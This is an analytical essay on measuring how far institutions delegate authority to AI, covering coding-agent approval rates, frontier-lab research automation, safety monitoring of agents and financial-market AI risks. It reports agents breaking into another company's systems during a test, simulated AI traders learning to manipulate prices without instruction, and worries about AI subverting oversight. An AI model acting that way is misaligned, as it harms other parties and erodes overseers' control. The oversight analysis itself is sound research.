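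A trial in real clinics supports the same conclusion. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether doctors with a chatbot's help wrote different notes from doctors without it. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets of notes apart, which suggests the doctors were not copying the chatbot's conclusions. But this doesn't show whether they would have noticed a serious mistake.

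Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed AI suggestions in a labelling task. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work or if they already thought well of AI. A bank that makes staff explain in writing why they rejected the AI's recommendation, but not why they accepted it, could therefore weaken its own oversight.

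Override rates are hard to interpret. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. A company's managers could therefore reject 45% of its AI's recommendations, which would look like vigorous oversight, without rejecting a biased system's advice any more often than a fair one's. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which also reports the experiment, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination.

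A better measure would compare how often people refuse when the AI is wrong with how often they refuse when it is right:

$$v = P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{AI wrong}) - P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{AI right})$$

A perfect approver scores 1, while someone who approves everything or rejects half of all requests at random scores 0. To calculate $v$, an institution has to know which of the AI's proposals were wrong. Armstrong and Shah suggest that employers introduce random errors and reward staff who catch them, which would provide this information. If an institution says its AI acts only after approval but its approvers score close to 0, the AI is in practice on the fourth rung or higher.

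### How often people let agents act alone

Coding agents provide unusually good data on approvals, because the software can record every one. An agent is an AI system with tools for taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. Claude Code, an agent made by Anthropic, originally asked for the user's approval before each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

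A 97% approval rate would be sensible if 97% of the requests were harmless. So Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company, which replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If nearly all everyday requests are safe and users rightly approve most of them, $v$ is roughly 0.136 minus the everyday refusal rate of 0.03, or 0.11. This is a rough estimate, since the 13.6% and 3% refusal rates come from different people.

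The testers were also working on a practice project rather than their own code, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic published the result as part of its case for replacing human approval with "auto mode", in which a separate AI classifier checks each action and blocks any it judges too risky. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In a post about the announcement, Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval requests wear people out. He wants more independent confirmation of the safety results, especially for attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the agent reads.

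In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers who had not chosen another setting. In October it announced that it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps. These changes move many users from the third rung to the fourth, and they may also make the work safer. An institution can reduce accidents while giving up authority, so a falling accident rate is not evidence that people are still in charge.

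Many users had already stopped approving individual actions. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

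Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign that experienced users are monitoring the agent and have changed how they supervise it. That is plausible, and people do seem to pay more attention to larger choices, since users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. But users most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections, or to stop an agent that was slow or doing too much. Interrupting also prevents damage only if someone is watching before it happens.

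The same study covers nearly a million actions by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Humans appeared to be involved in 67% of actions on the most complex tasks and 87% on the simplest. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic can't see whether a customer's staff review the results later.

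These averages give every action the same weight, so an edit to a test file counts as much as a sale of shares. The 0.8% of actions that were irreversible amount to about 8,000, and the percentage does not show whether they were routine emails or something far more serious. Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, so the study provides much less evidence about delegation in banks or government offices.

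### From doing the work to supervising it

Employees in other fields are also spending less time carrying out tasks and more time overseeing them. Armstrong and Shah found this shift across more than 20 companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing. Their research team interviewed executives, managers and employees between 2023 and 2025, according to MIT Sloan. Some customer service staff now watch a bot talk to customers, and lawyers review documents that AI has searched or drafted.

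The study found no significant layoffs linked to AI, and Armstrong and Shah describe most of the changes as incremental. They also think AI agents are, so far, a modest step beyond the older software that automated routine office work, since humans supervised that software too. But most of the companies were established and had large workforces, so they would be slow to change even if AI eventually transformed their industries. The interviews also ended before the use of agents grew rapidly in 2026.

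An institution could hand authority to AI without changing its headcount or job titles. A claims handler who used to settle 20 claims a day might now supervise an AI that settles 2,000. If the handler reads ten of them closely, the AI effectively decides the other 1,990, even though the handler officially supervises them all.

Good supervision also requires people who could do the work themselves. At the drug company BMS, staff use AI to prepare applications for drug approval, which draw on many areas of expertise. Armstrong and Shah point out that a novice could rely on trusted human experts but could not tell whether the AI's output was reliable. If nobody learns by doing the work, each generation of supervisors will be less able to check it than the last, and returning it to humans will take longer. Many of the companies also moved from building their own AI tools to buying them, which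 reduced the pressure to develop technical expertise in-house.

Many companies at first judged an AI tool by how many employees used it, and finance departments later wanted evidence that it was worth the money. Both are reasonable business measures, but neither shows how much authority a company has handed to the tool, because a tool could do well on both whether staff checked its output carefully or not at all.

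### Measuring delegation across society

Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics for whole economies, cultures and states. Three of the economic metrics are directly relevant to delegation, but existing figures only partly cover each one.

| Proposed metric | Closest figures | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | Labour's share of GDP | How much of the rest comes from AI |
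| Share of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI | Surveys of tasks that AI has taken over | Who makes the decisions, and how much each one matters |
| Scale of unsupervised AI spending | Surveys and payment records of what firms spend on AI | What AI systems themselves spend |

A few companies publish partial figures, such as Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research is led by AI. Anthropic also studied agents and found some that traded cryptocurrency for profit with a high degree of autonomy, but it could not tell whether the trades were real. Banks and payment companies could measure unsupervised spending more directly by marking each transaction an agent starts and recording whether a person approved it.

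For culture, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of widely consumed content that AI creates, and how common and deep human-AI relationships become. Their political metrics include the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand it, and AI's role in courts, policymaking and security services. Anyone can measure the complexity of published laws, although laws were hard to read long before AI. Outsiders would find it much harder to learn what AI does inside a security service.

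They also leave open how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. The ladder only partly solves this problem, because it puts a doctor who asks an AI for a second opinion on the same second rung as one who always adopts its diagnosis. Telling them apart requires a test that includes AI diagnoses with known errors, to see whether each doctor rejects them.

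### Why the weights matter

To calculate the share of major corporate decisions that AI primarily makes, someone has to define "primarily" and "major". The first depends on how much AI contributes to each decision and the second on how much the decision matters. A simple index combines the two:

$$D = \sum_i w_i d_i$$

Here $w_i$ is institution $i$'s share of all decision weight, and the shares add up to 1. The delegation score $d_i$ runs from 0 if people decide everything to 1 if AI does. $D$ is the share of decision weight that institutions have delegated to AI.

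As an illustration with invented numbers, take a society with 1,000 institutions in which ten hold half of all decision weight and the other 990 share the rest equally. If 400 ordinary institutions adopt AI with a delegation score of 0.1, the adoption rate is 40% and the delegated weight is

$$\frac{400}{990} \times 0.5 \times 0.1 \approx 2\%$$

If only the ten adopt AI, but with a score of 0.6, the adoption rate is 1% and the delegated weight is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. This society has handed over about 15 times as much authority as the other, despite far less adoption.

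This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the ten hold half the weight. If they hold a tenth, the gap nearly closes.

| Who adopts AI | Adoption rate | Delegated weight if the ten hold half | Delegated weight if the ten hold a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 ordinary institutions, at 0.1 | 40% | 2% | 3.6% |
| Only the ten, at 0.6 | 1% | 30% | 6% |

The two cases transfer equal authority to AI if the ten institutions hold about 6.3% of the weight. If they hold less, widespread shallow adoption transfers more authority than deep adoption by the ten.

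The delegation scores are uncertain too. The ladder ranks the rungs but gives no basis for scoring action after approval at 0.5 rather than 0.3 or 0.8. Automation bias adds to the uncertainty. If staff at the 400 ordinary institutions approve nearly everything their AI suggests, those institutions' true score might be 0.3 instead of 0.1. Their delegated weight would then be 6% if the ten hold half the weight, well below the 30% from deep adoption by the ten. If the ten hold a tenth, it would be 10.9%, more than the 6% from deep adoption by the ten.

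The weights can't come from a neutral source, because how much an institution matters depends on the human check in question. A separate index for each check, published with the range of results under different plausible weights, would be more informative than a single number for society as a whole.

An index that adds up institutions' weighted scores will miss vetoes, even if the weights are perfect. Suppose one of the 990 ordinary institutions is a court that can annul anything the ten decide. If the ten hold half the weight and the 990 split the rest equally, the court's share is about 0.05%. Handing the court entirely to AI would raise the index by only about 0.05 percentage points, even if its human judges had been the last people able to stop the ten.

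Giving the court a larger weight would not fully solve this, because the importance of its veto depends on what the other institutions do. Losing the human judges removes one safeguard among several if people run those institutions, but it may remove the only one left if AI runs them. The Banzhaf index accounts for vetoes better, but only within a single voting body. For a whole society, it would be safer to list the vetoes separately and record who can use each one and when someone last did.

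## Frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies, the few that build the most capable models, are strong candidates for pivotal institutions. Many other organisations rely on their models, and the companies increasingly use those models to build the next ones. If AI came to make the important choices in building new models, it could affect people everywhere even if no more workplaces adopted it.

### How a company's choices reach everyone else

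*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides AI research and development into coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI can already do part of this work. Disempowerment could follow in four steps.

1. AI does more of the research, so the company's staff see less of it first-hand and understand it less well.
2. The company trains a new model. AI has made some of the choices that shape the model's behaviour, such as what to leave out of its training data, and people may have checked those choices only briefly.
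3. The new model replaces the old one in products that people already use. A bank that chose an AI supplier two years ago now gets its loan recommendations from a different model.
4. The company uses the new model to build its successor, and AI's share of the work grows again.

Chan and colleagues describe how staff could lose their understanding and how AI research could become self-reinforcing. The spread to customers is an inference from how companies sell AI. Anthropic set a small precedent when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code, which changed how people used a product they already had. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also involves a supplier's continuing influence over its models.

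This route depends on existing adoption but needs no more. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems each week in early 2026. The effect on each customer depends on how they use the model. Deep integration at an AI company is therefore most dangerous when some of its customers have also delegated important decisions to its models.

Customers can also partly protect themselves by testing a new model before relying on it, or by moving to another supplier if they dislike it. How much this helps depends on how different the suppliers' models are.

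### When many institutions rely on the same model

Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers relying on the same system. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two employers that hire from the same pool of applicants. Each can rank the applicants with a shared algorithm or with its own recruiters, who are less accurate than the algorithm. In some cases, each employer does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet the two together end up with worse hires than if both had used their recruiters. Once one employer has hired the algorithm's top choice, the other gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas separate recruiters might have found a good applicant whom the algorithm had underrated.

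Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure how far such systems fail the same people. It divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently:

$$H = \frac{P(\text{all } n \text{ systems fail the same person})}{\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{system } i \text{ fails that person})}$$

Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all five will reject only one good applicant in 100,000. If they use the same model in the same way, all five will reject one in ten, and $H$ is 10,000.

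In one set of experiments, systems that shared training data were reliably more likely to fail the same people. Results were mixed for systems built on the same underlying model, and depended on how developers had adapted the model to each task. So two banks with the same AI supplier will not necessarily turn down the same customers.

Using different AI suppliers may do little to protect a customer from a model's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. If that continues, a customer who leaves one frontier company for another will often get much the same judgement.

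All three papers study mistakes in individual decisions. Gradual disempowerment might also involve changes that no test would mark as mistakes, such as advice that slightly favours whatever is easiest to automate. The research still makes it plausible that such a change would appear in many institutions at once.

### How much of the work AI does

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported in October. Chan and colleagues cite an early 2026 figure of 50% for new code at Google. These percentages don't show who was in control, because an engineer could specify exactly what the code should do and read every line. But according to the same filing, each Anthropic engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Nobody can read 45 times as much code as carefully as before,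 so either software does most of the checking or much of the code gets only a quick look.

Anthropic has also tried to measure research as a whole. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimated the first by having its own models rate how much of the work AI was doing. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that, by this estimate, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

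"Leads" ranks above "AI collaborates" on the scale, and more than 90% of the work reached at least that lower level, according to the Chinese news outlet Jiemian's *Anthropic Discloses AI Development Measures* (2026). None of the work was fully autonomous, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026). So Claude led about a quarter of the work under human supervision and collaborated with people on most of the rest.

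The 26% figure is uncertain because Claude models rated Claude's own contribution, and a newer model might rate the same work differently. It also doesn't measure how much each piece of work mattered, or whether the supervisors could have done it themselves. Still, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to come entirely from changes in the rating.

OpenAI reports similar kinds of figures. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research division also runs 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human working day. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) notes that this measures running time, not results. An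 agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment adds a full day to the count.

### What AI still does badly

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public model had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best reached up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers.

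Models did worse when the work required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This gap matters for control because deciding what to test or which idea to pursue shapes a model more than writing the code does.

OpenAI also found uneven results within its own research. Agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference (running a trained model), according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

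In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could carry out a whole project. It asked them to find a new training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test covered only one technique, so the result may not be typical, but it suggests that people were still supplying many of the important ideas.

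AI can speed up research a lot without being able to do all of it. METR examined confidential data at Anthropic and interviewed staff there. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's findings that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase.

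In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that full automation of AI research now looks closer, but thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. Outsiders can't easily settle this because, as METR discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

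### Can oversight keep up?

Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the amount of oversight AI research needs minus the amount it gets. Faster research can widen the gap even if oversight improves just as fast. Suppose a team should do 100 hours of review a week and manages 80. If AI triples both figures, the team still does 80% of the review it should, but the shortfall grows from 20 hours to 60.

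Automation could also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and a company can monitor them constantly, which few employees would accept. But AI may produce results that people find hard to understand, and companies may spend the time it saves on building more capable models instead of checking them.

Anthropic had more than 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at the same time in August 2026, and spent between 6% and 12% of its computing power on safety monitoring, depending on the type of research. These figures come from a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic Says Claude Leads 26% of Its Research and Development* (Syzov, 2026). People can't watch 30,000 agents individually, so they must rely on software to pick out the actions worth examining. The share of computing power spent on monitoring doesn't show how many serious problems it catches.

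Anthropic's August 2026 risk report concluded that the chance of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In one of METR's reviews of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

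Their agreement is therefore reassuring only while the models remain limited. Time horizons that double every 3.6 months grow about tenfold in a year. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

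### Who decides what to train and release?

People at these companies still make the largest decisions, and in late 2026 they made several that delayed their work. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI also paused some training after its agents broke into another company's systems during a test in July, according to Syzov.

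Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that the company wanted better security and alignment first and that no incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models.

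These delays show that people can still say no, but they had little effect on the likely course of AI development. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effects in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. It estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues while the training run waits. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the postponement.

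The 14-day wait could matter more because it would apply to each major new model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept it up as AI research accelerated, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Under the same forecasting model, that would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates all have wide uncertainty.

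Anthropic's leaders could also have paused for longer, so the small effect doesn't prove that they have lost control. It may be better evidence of competitive pressure. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This resembles Critch's story of boards that would all like to slow down but are afraid to do it alone, except that Anthropic did slow down a little.

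The companies' chief scientists are discussing shared limits. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), describes an OpenAI proposal based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Companies would agree not to cross a given level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the second stage, in which models learn skills such as writing code. A model could therefore become much better at AI research without crossing a limit based on loss alone.

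### What outside assessors can do

Anthropic and OpenAI now let outsiders inspect their work. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the staff's reports but can't veto them, whereas it could have blocked the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope.

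Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to AI companies to restrain Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges wrote before Anthropic published the October terms, which make METR's reports harder to suppress, but the point about authority still holds. An assessor can warn the public about a training run but can't stop it, whereas a court could if the lawsuits seeking to halt development succeeded.

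The assessors' work has substance, since they have already published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic. They would help most in judging gradual disempowerment by providing data on who makes particular decisions. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track AI's use in high-stakes decisions, AI's permissions, how researchers spend their time, and cases where AI subverts oversight. Companies could report the sensitive figures to governments in confidence.

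### Which rung of the ladder?

The evidence supports different rungs for different decisions. These ratings are inferences, mostly from what two companies have disclosed.

| Decision | Most likely rung | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code and running experiments | Acts after approval, or acts subject to later review | Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and thousands of agents work at once |
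| Carrying out defined research tasks | Mostly acts subject to later review | Claude leads a quarter of research under supervision, and OpenAI's "intern" works under human direction |
| Choosing research directions | Informs or recommends | OpenAI's staff still set priorities, and models do badly at designing tests |
| Training and releasing models | Informs or recommends | Executives delayed a training run and shelved a release |

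AI now does most of the daily work with much more autonomy than before, but people still make the decisions that matter most to everyone else. Neither company's evidence shows that its research overall has reached the highest level of autonomy, where AI sets its own tasks.

The ratings for code could be too low if approval is a formality. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists code reviews, isolated test environments, classifiers that block actions, and monitoring afterwards among its safeguards. Anthropic's engineers are presumably more careful than the testers who approved dangerous commands in its Claude Code experiment, but confirming that would take a test with planted errors.

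Executives' control could also weaken even if they still sign off on decisions. Claude rates how much research it leads, and the risk report includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. These judgements are useful as a second opinion. But if AI also ran the tests, summarised the results and drafted the options, a chief executive could still approve every release without any independent way to judge it.

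Taking work back from AI may already be difficult. When METR repeated a trial of how much AI speeds up software developers, some declined to take part or held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). They could presumably still have done those tasks without AI, but they did not want to. A drill that switched off AI for a single research team would be a better test of this difficulty than the six-week delay. The delay does not test it, because Anthropic's researchers could keep using Claude throughout.

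For now, this looks more like power concentration than human disempowerment, because executives can still stop a training run or a release. Chan and colleagues warn that if companies come to need far fewer researchers, a handful of people with few checks on them could end up making the decisions about dangerous capabilities. It is unclear whether researchers could still restrain those people, because the published figures don't show how many researchers a company could now do without.

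## Large financial firms and online platforms

Banks and investment funds decide which businesses and households get money, while online platforms decide which posts, songs and products people notice. Both handed much of this work to software long before chatbots existed, so they have a longer record than AI companies do. That record includes a market crash and several large experiments.

### How one financial firm's decision reaches others

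Trading spreads decisions through prices. When a fund's program sells shares, the price falls, and programs at other funds respond within milliseconds. Nobody at those funds has to agree with, or even know, the first fund's reasons for selling.

Problems in lending develop more slowly. Suppose several banks use models that underestimate the risk of lending against city flats. The banks lend freely, buyers bid up prices, and existing loans look safer because the flats securing them are worth more. For a while, the data seem to confirm the models. This example is an inference, but the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes the same general danger. If widely used models share a weakness, many firms could misprice credit and lend to the wrong borrowers, and some households and businesses could lose access to financial services.

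Risk systems can make firms sell without anyone choosing to. Many funds limit how much they could plausibly lose in a day. In a simple version, the largest position a fund may hold is

$$P = \frac{L}{k\sigma}$$

where $L$ is the loss limit, $\sigma$ is the estimated daily volatility of the investment and $k$ reflects how cautious the fund wants to be. With a limit of $200 million, a $k$ of 2 and volatility of 1%, the fund can hold $10 billion. If the estimate of volatility rises to 2%, it can hold only $5 billion and must sell the rest. Ten such funds with the same risk model would all have to sell at once, $50 billion between them. Their sales would push prices down and the volatility estimate up, which would lower the limit again. Funds with different models would reach their limits at different times, and some of them could buy while others sold.

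Similar trading strategies can disrupt markets even without AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that many hedge funds trade government bonds with borrowed money and follow similar strategies in several countries. When some cut their positions in 2026, they seem to have helped push up French borrowing costs, though the effect on other countries was limited.

### The flash crash of 2010

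On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Two market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, reconstructed the event in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). At 2:32 pm, a large investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

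That rule works if high volume means there are plenty of buyers. But high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within moments, bought many of the contracts and then traded them back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the original program sold even faster. The futures fell by more than 5% in under five minutes.

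At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and then began to recover. Individual shares took longer. Some traded at a cent or $100,000, but most prices had returned to normal by about 3 pm. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels.

People still disagree about the cause. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) concluded that high-frequency traders did not start the fall but made it worse. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, later pleaded guilty to placing large orders that he intended to cancel, including on that day. No explanation of the crash depends on advanced AI. A program with a one-line rule could do this much damage because people had let it act without approval, and other programs responded faster than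 any person could.

The five-second pause worked because it stopped the programs from responding to each other, and because investors with cash still thought the shares were worth buying. Pauses can also make things worse. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds, and traders struggled to value funds whose underlying shares had stopped trading. According to remarks published by the ECB (2026), circuit breakers may also work less well in private or fragmented markets, which AI could make as fast as the stock market.

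A flash crash or an outage like CrowdStrike's is obvious at once, but a slower failure may not be. A five-second pause could not have prevented the failure in the city-flat example, because the housing market would have looked healthy until the loans failed.

### How much authority have financial firms handed over?

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), received answers from 118 firms. The firms reported that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making and that 2% were fully autonomous.

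The 55% figure mostly reflects systems other than chatbots. Gradient boosting, an established method that combines many small decision trees, was the most common type of model, at 32% of uses. Foundation models, the kind behind chatbots, made up 17%. Fraud detection was one of the most popular uses, and a system that blocks a suspicious card payment has to act before any employee could look at it.

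The 2% of uses that were fully autonomous could be trivial or very serious. The median large international bank in the survey had 49 uses of AI, so 2% would be about one use. Firms rated 16% of all uses as highly material, meaning they could have a large effect on the business or its customers. The headline figures don't show whether any of these were also fully autonomous.

The next edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out in October 2026 and included questions about agents. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms took part, and 105 completed the full survey, which included the detailed questions about agents. The table places their answers on the ladder of delegation; this placement is an inference.

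| What the agents do | Firms that have them | Closest rung |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% | Informs or recommends |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | Acts subject to later review |
| Act alone, but need approval for certain actions | 22% | Acts after approval for some actions, and subject to later review for others |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% | Acts subject to later review, or sets its own tasks |

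Both surveys put full autonomy at 2%, but the 2024 figure is a share of uses and the 2026 figure is a share of firms, so they don't show that the level stayed the same. If every firm let one in every 50 of its agents run freely, the first measure would be 2% and the second 100%. The 2026 figure also represents only about two of the 105 firms, and it matters a great deal whether they are small brokers or large banks.

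Firms still rarely use agents for the most sensitive decisions. No more than 9% expected to use them to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers within the next year. ifeng's *Three Concerns About AI Trading* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times article, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide on trades. Because these firms are so large, this matters more than many of the survey's answers.

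Trading can be automated without AI agents. The program that sold futures in 2010 would not have counted as an AI agent, and rules-based programs still do much of the trading in busy markets. The Bank of England's 2025 report also found that some trading firms already used established AI methods to improve the predictions these programs rely on. An executive could truthfully say that AI makes no trading decisions even when software sets the timing, price and quantity of trades.

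Insurance and lending deserve at least as much attention as trading. According to the same report, insurers widely use AI models to set prices and decide whom to cover. Lenders were still at an early stage overall in using AI to manage credit risk, though some used it to screen applicants and set prices. A household that an insurer's model classifies as too risky gets no cover and may not know that a model was involved.

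Firms seem better at writing rules than at checking what their systems do. In the 2026 survey, 94% had firm-wide policies or standards for AI, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews. The firms reported this themselves, and nobody independently checked their answers.

In November 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged that the use of agents in systemically important functions was still limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). That looks right on this evidence, but their use may not stay limited. In June, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in *Agents of change* that autonomous trading could spread quickly, and doubted that a human could realistically approve everything agents do.

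### When models make the same mistakes

Regulators worry more about many firms' systems responding in the same way than about any one system. The Financial Policy Committee points out that AI agents could speed up withdrawals or sales even if each agent did exactly what its owner wanted. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about society in general.

The best evidence so far comes from simulations. In research at the Wharton business school, which ifeng also describes, AI trading programs that could not communicate still came to manipulate prices just by responding to each other's trades. Nobody had told them to collude, so a regulator looking for an agreement would find none.

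The Bank of England is running its own simulations in Project Logos, with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Language models act as portfolio managers in an artificial market, and researchers study which design features make them herd, buying and selling together. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank described this work to a parliamentary committee that had accused it of a "wait-and-see" approach. Breeden suggests that the results could help decide whether markets need kill switches for faulty AI, or whether public aims such as market stability should be built into agents' goals.

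Simulated markets leave out a lot, including fear of prosecution and the managers who step in when a strategy loses money. But waiting for evidence from real markets is risky, because if half of all trading firms had already adopted similar agents, a crash might be the first convincing evidence of herding.

Shared suppliers make correlated errors more likely. In Britain, outside suppliers provided 35% of the AI systems that firms rated highly material in 2024, and 53% in 2026. Three companies accounted for 79% of the reported relationships with cloud and computing providers. Only 24% of firms thought they deeply understood the outside systems they used, according to ifeng, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances.

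A failure at a cloud company could stop many banks from operating, much as the CrowdStrike update did, whereas a flaw in a shared model could change their lending decisions while they stayed open. The 79% measures only dependence on cloud companies. As a rough measure of dependence on shared models, the 2024 survey found that the three most common suppliers of AI models made up 44% of all those named, up from 18% in 2022.

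International work on this mostly aims to monitor and manage it. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from major economies, published indicators for monitoring reliance on AI suppliers, including how critical the suppliers are and how easily firms could replace them (FSB, 2025). It also proposed 12 practices for financial firms, and Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026) describes the first four as concerning governance across the organisation. Good governance at each bank would help with faulty models, but it wouldn't stop well-run banks from all choosing the same model.

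Regulators may also struggle to follow what firms are doing with AI. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 40% of firms described their use of AI as advanced, compared with 20% of regulators.

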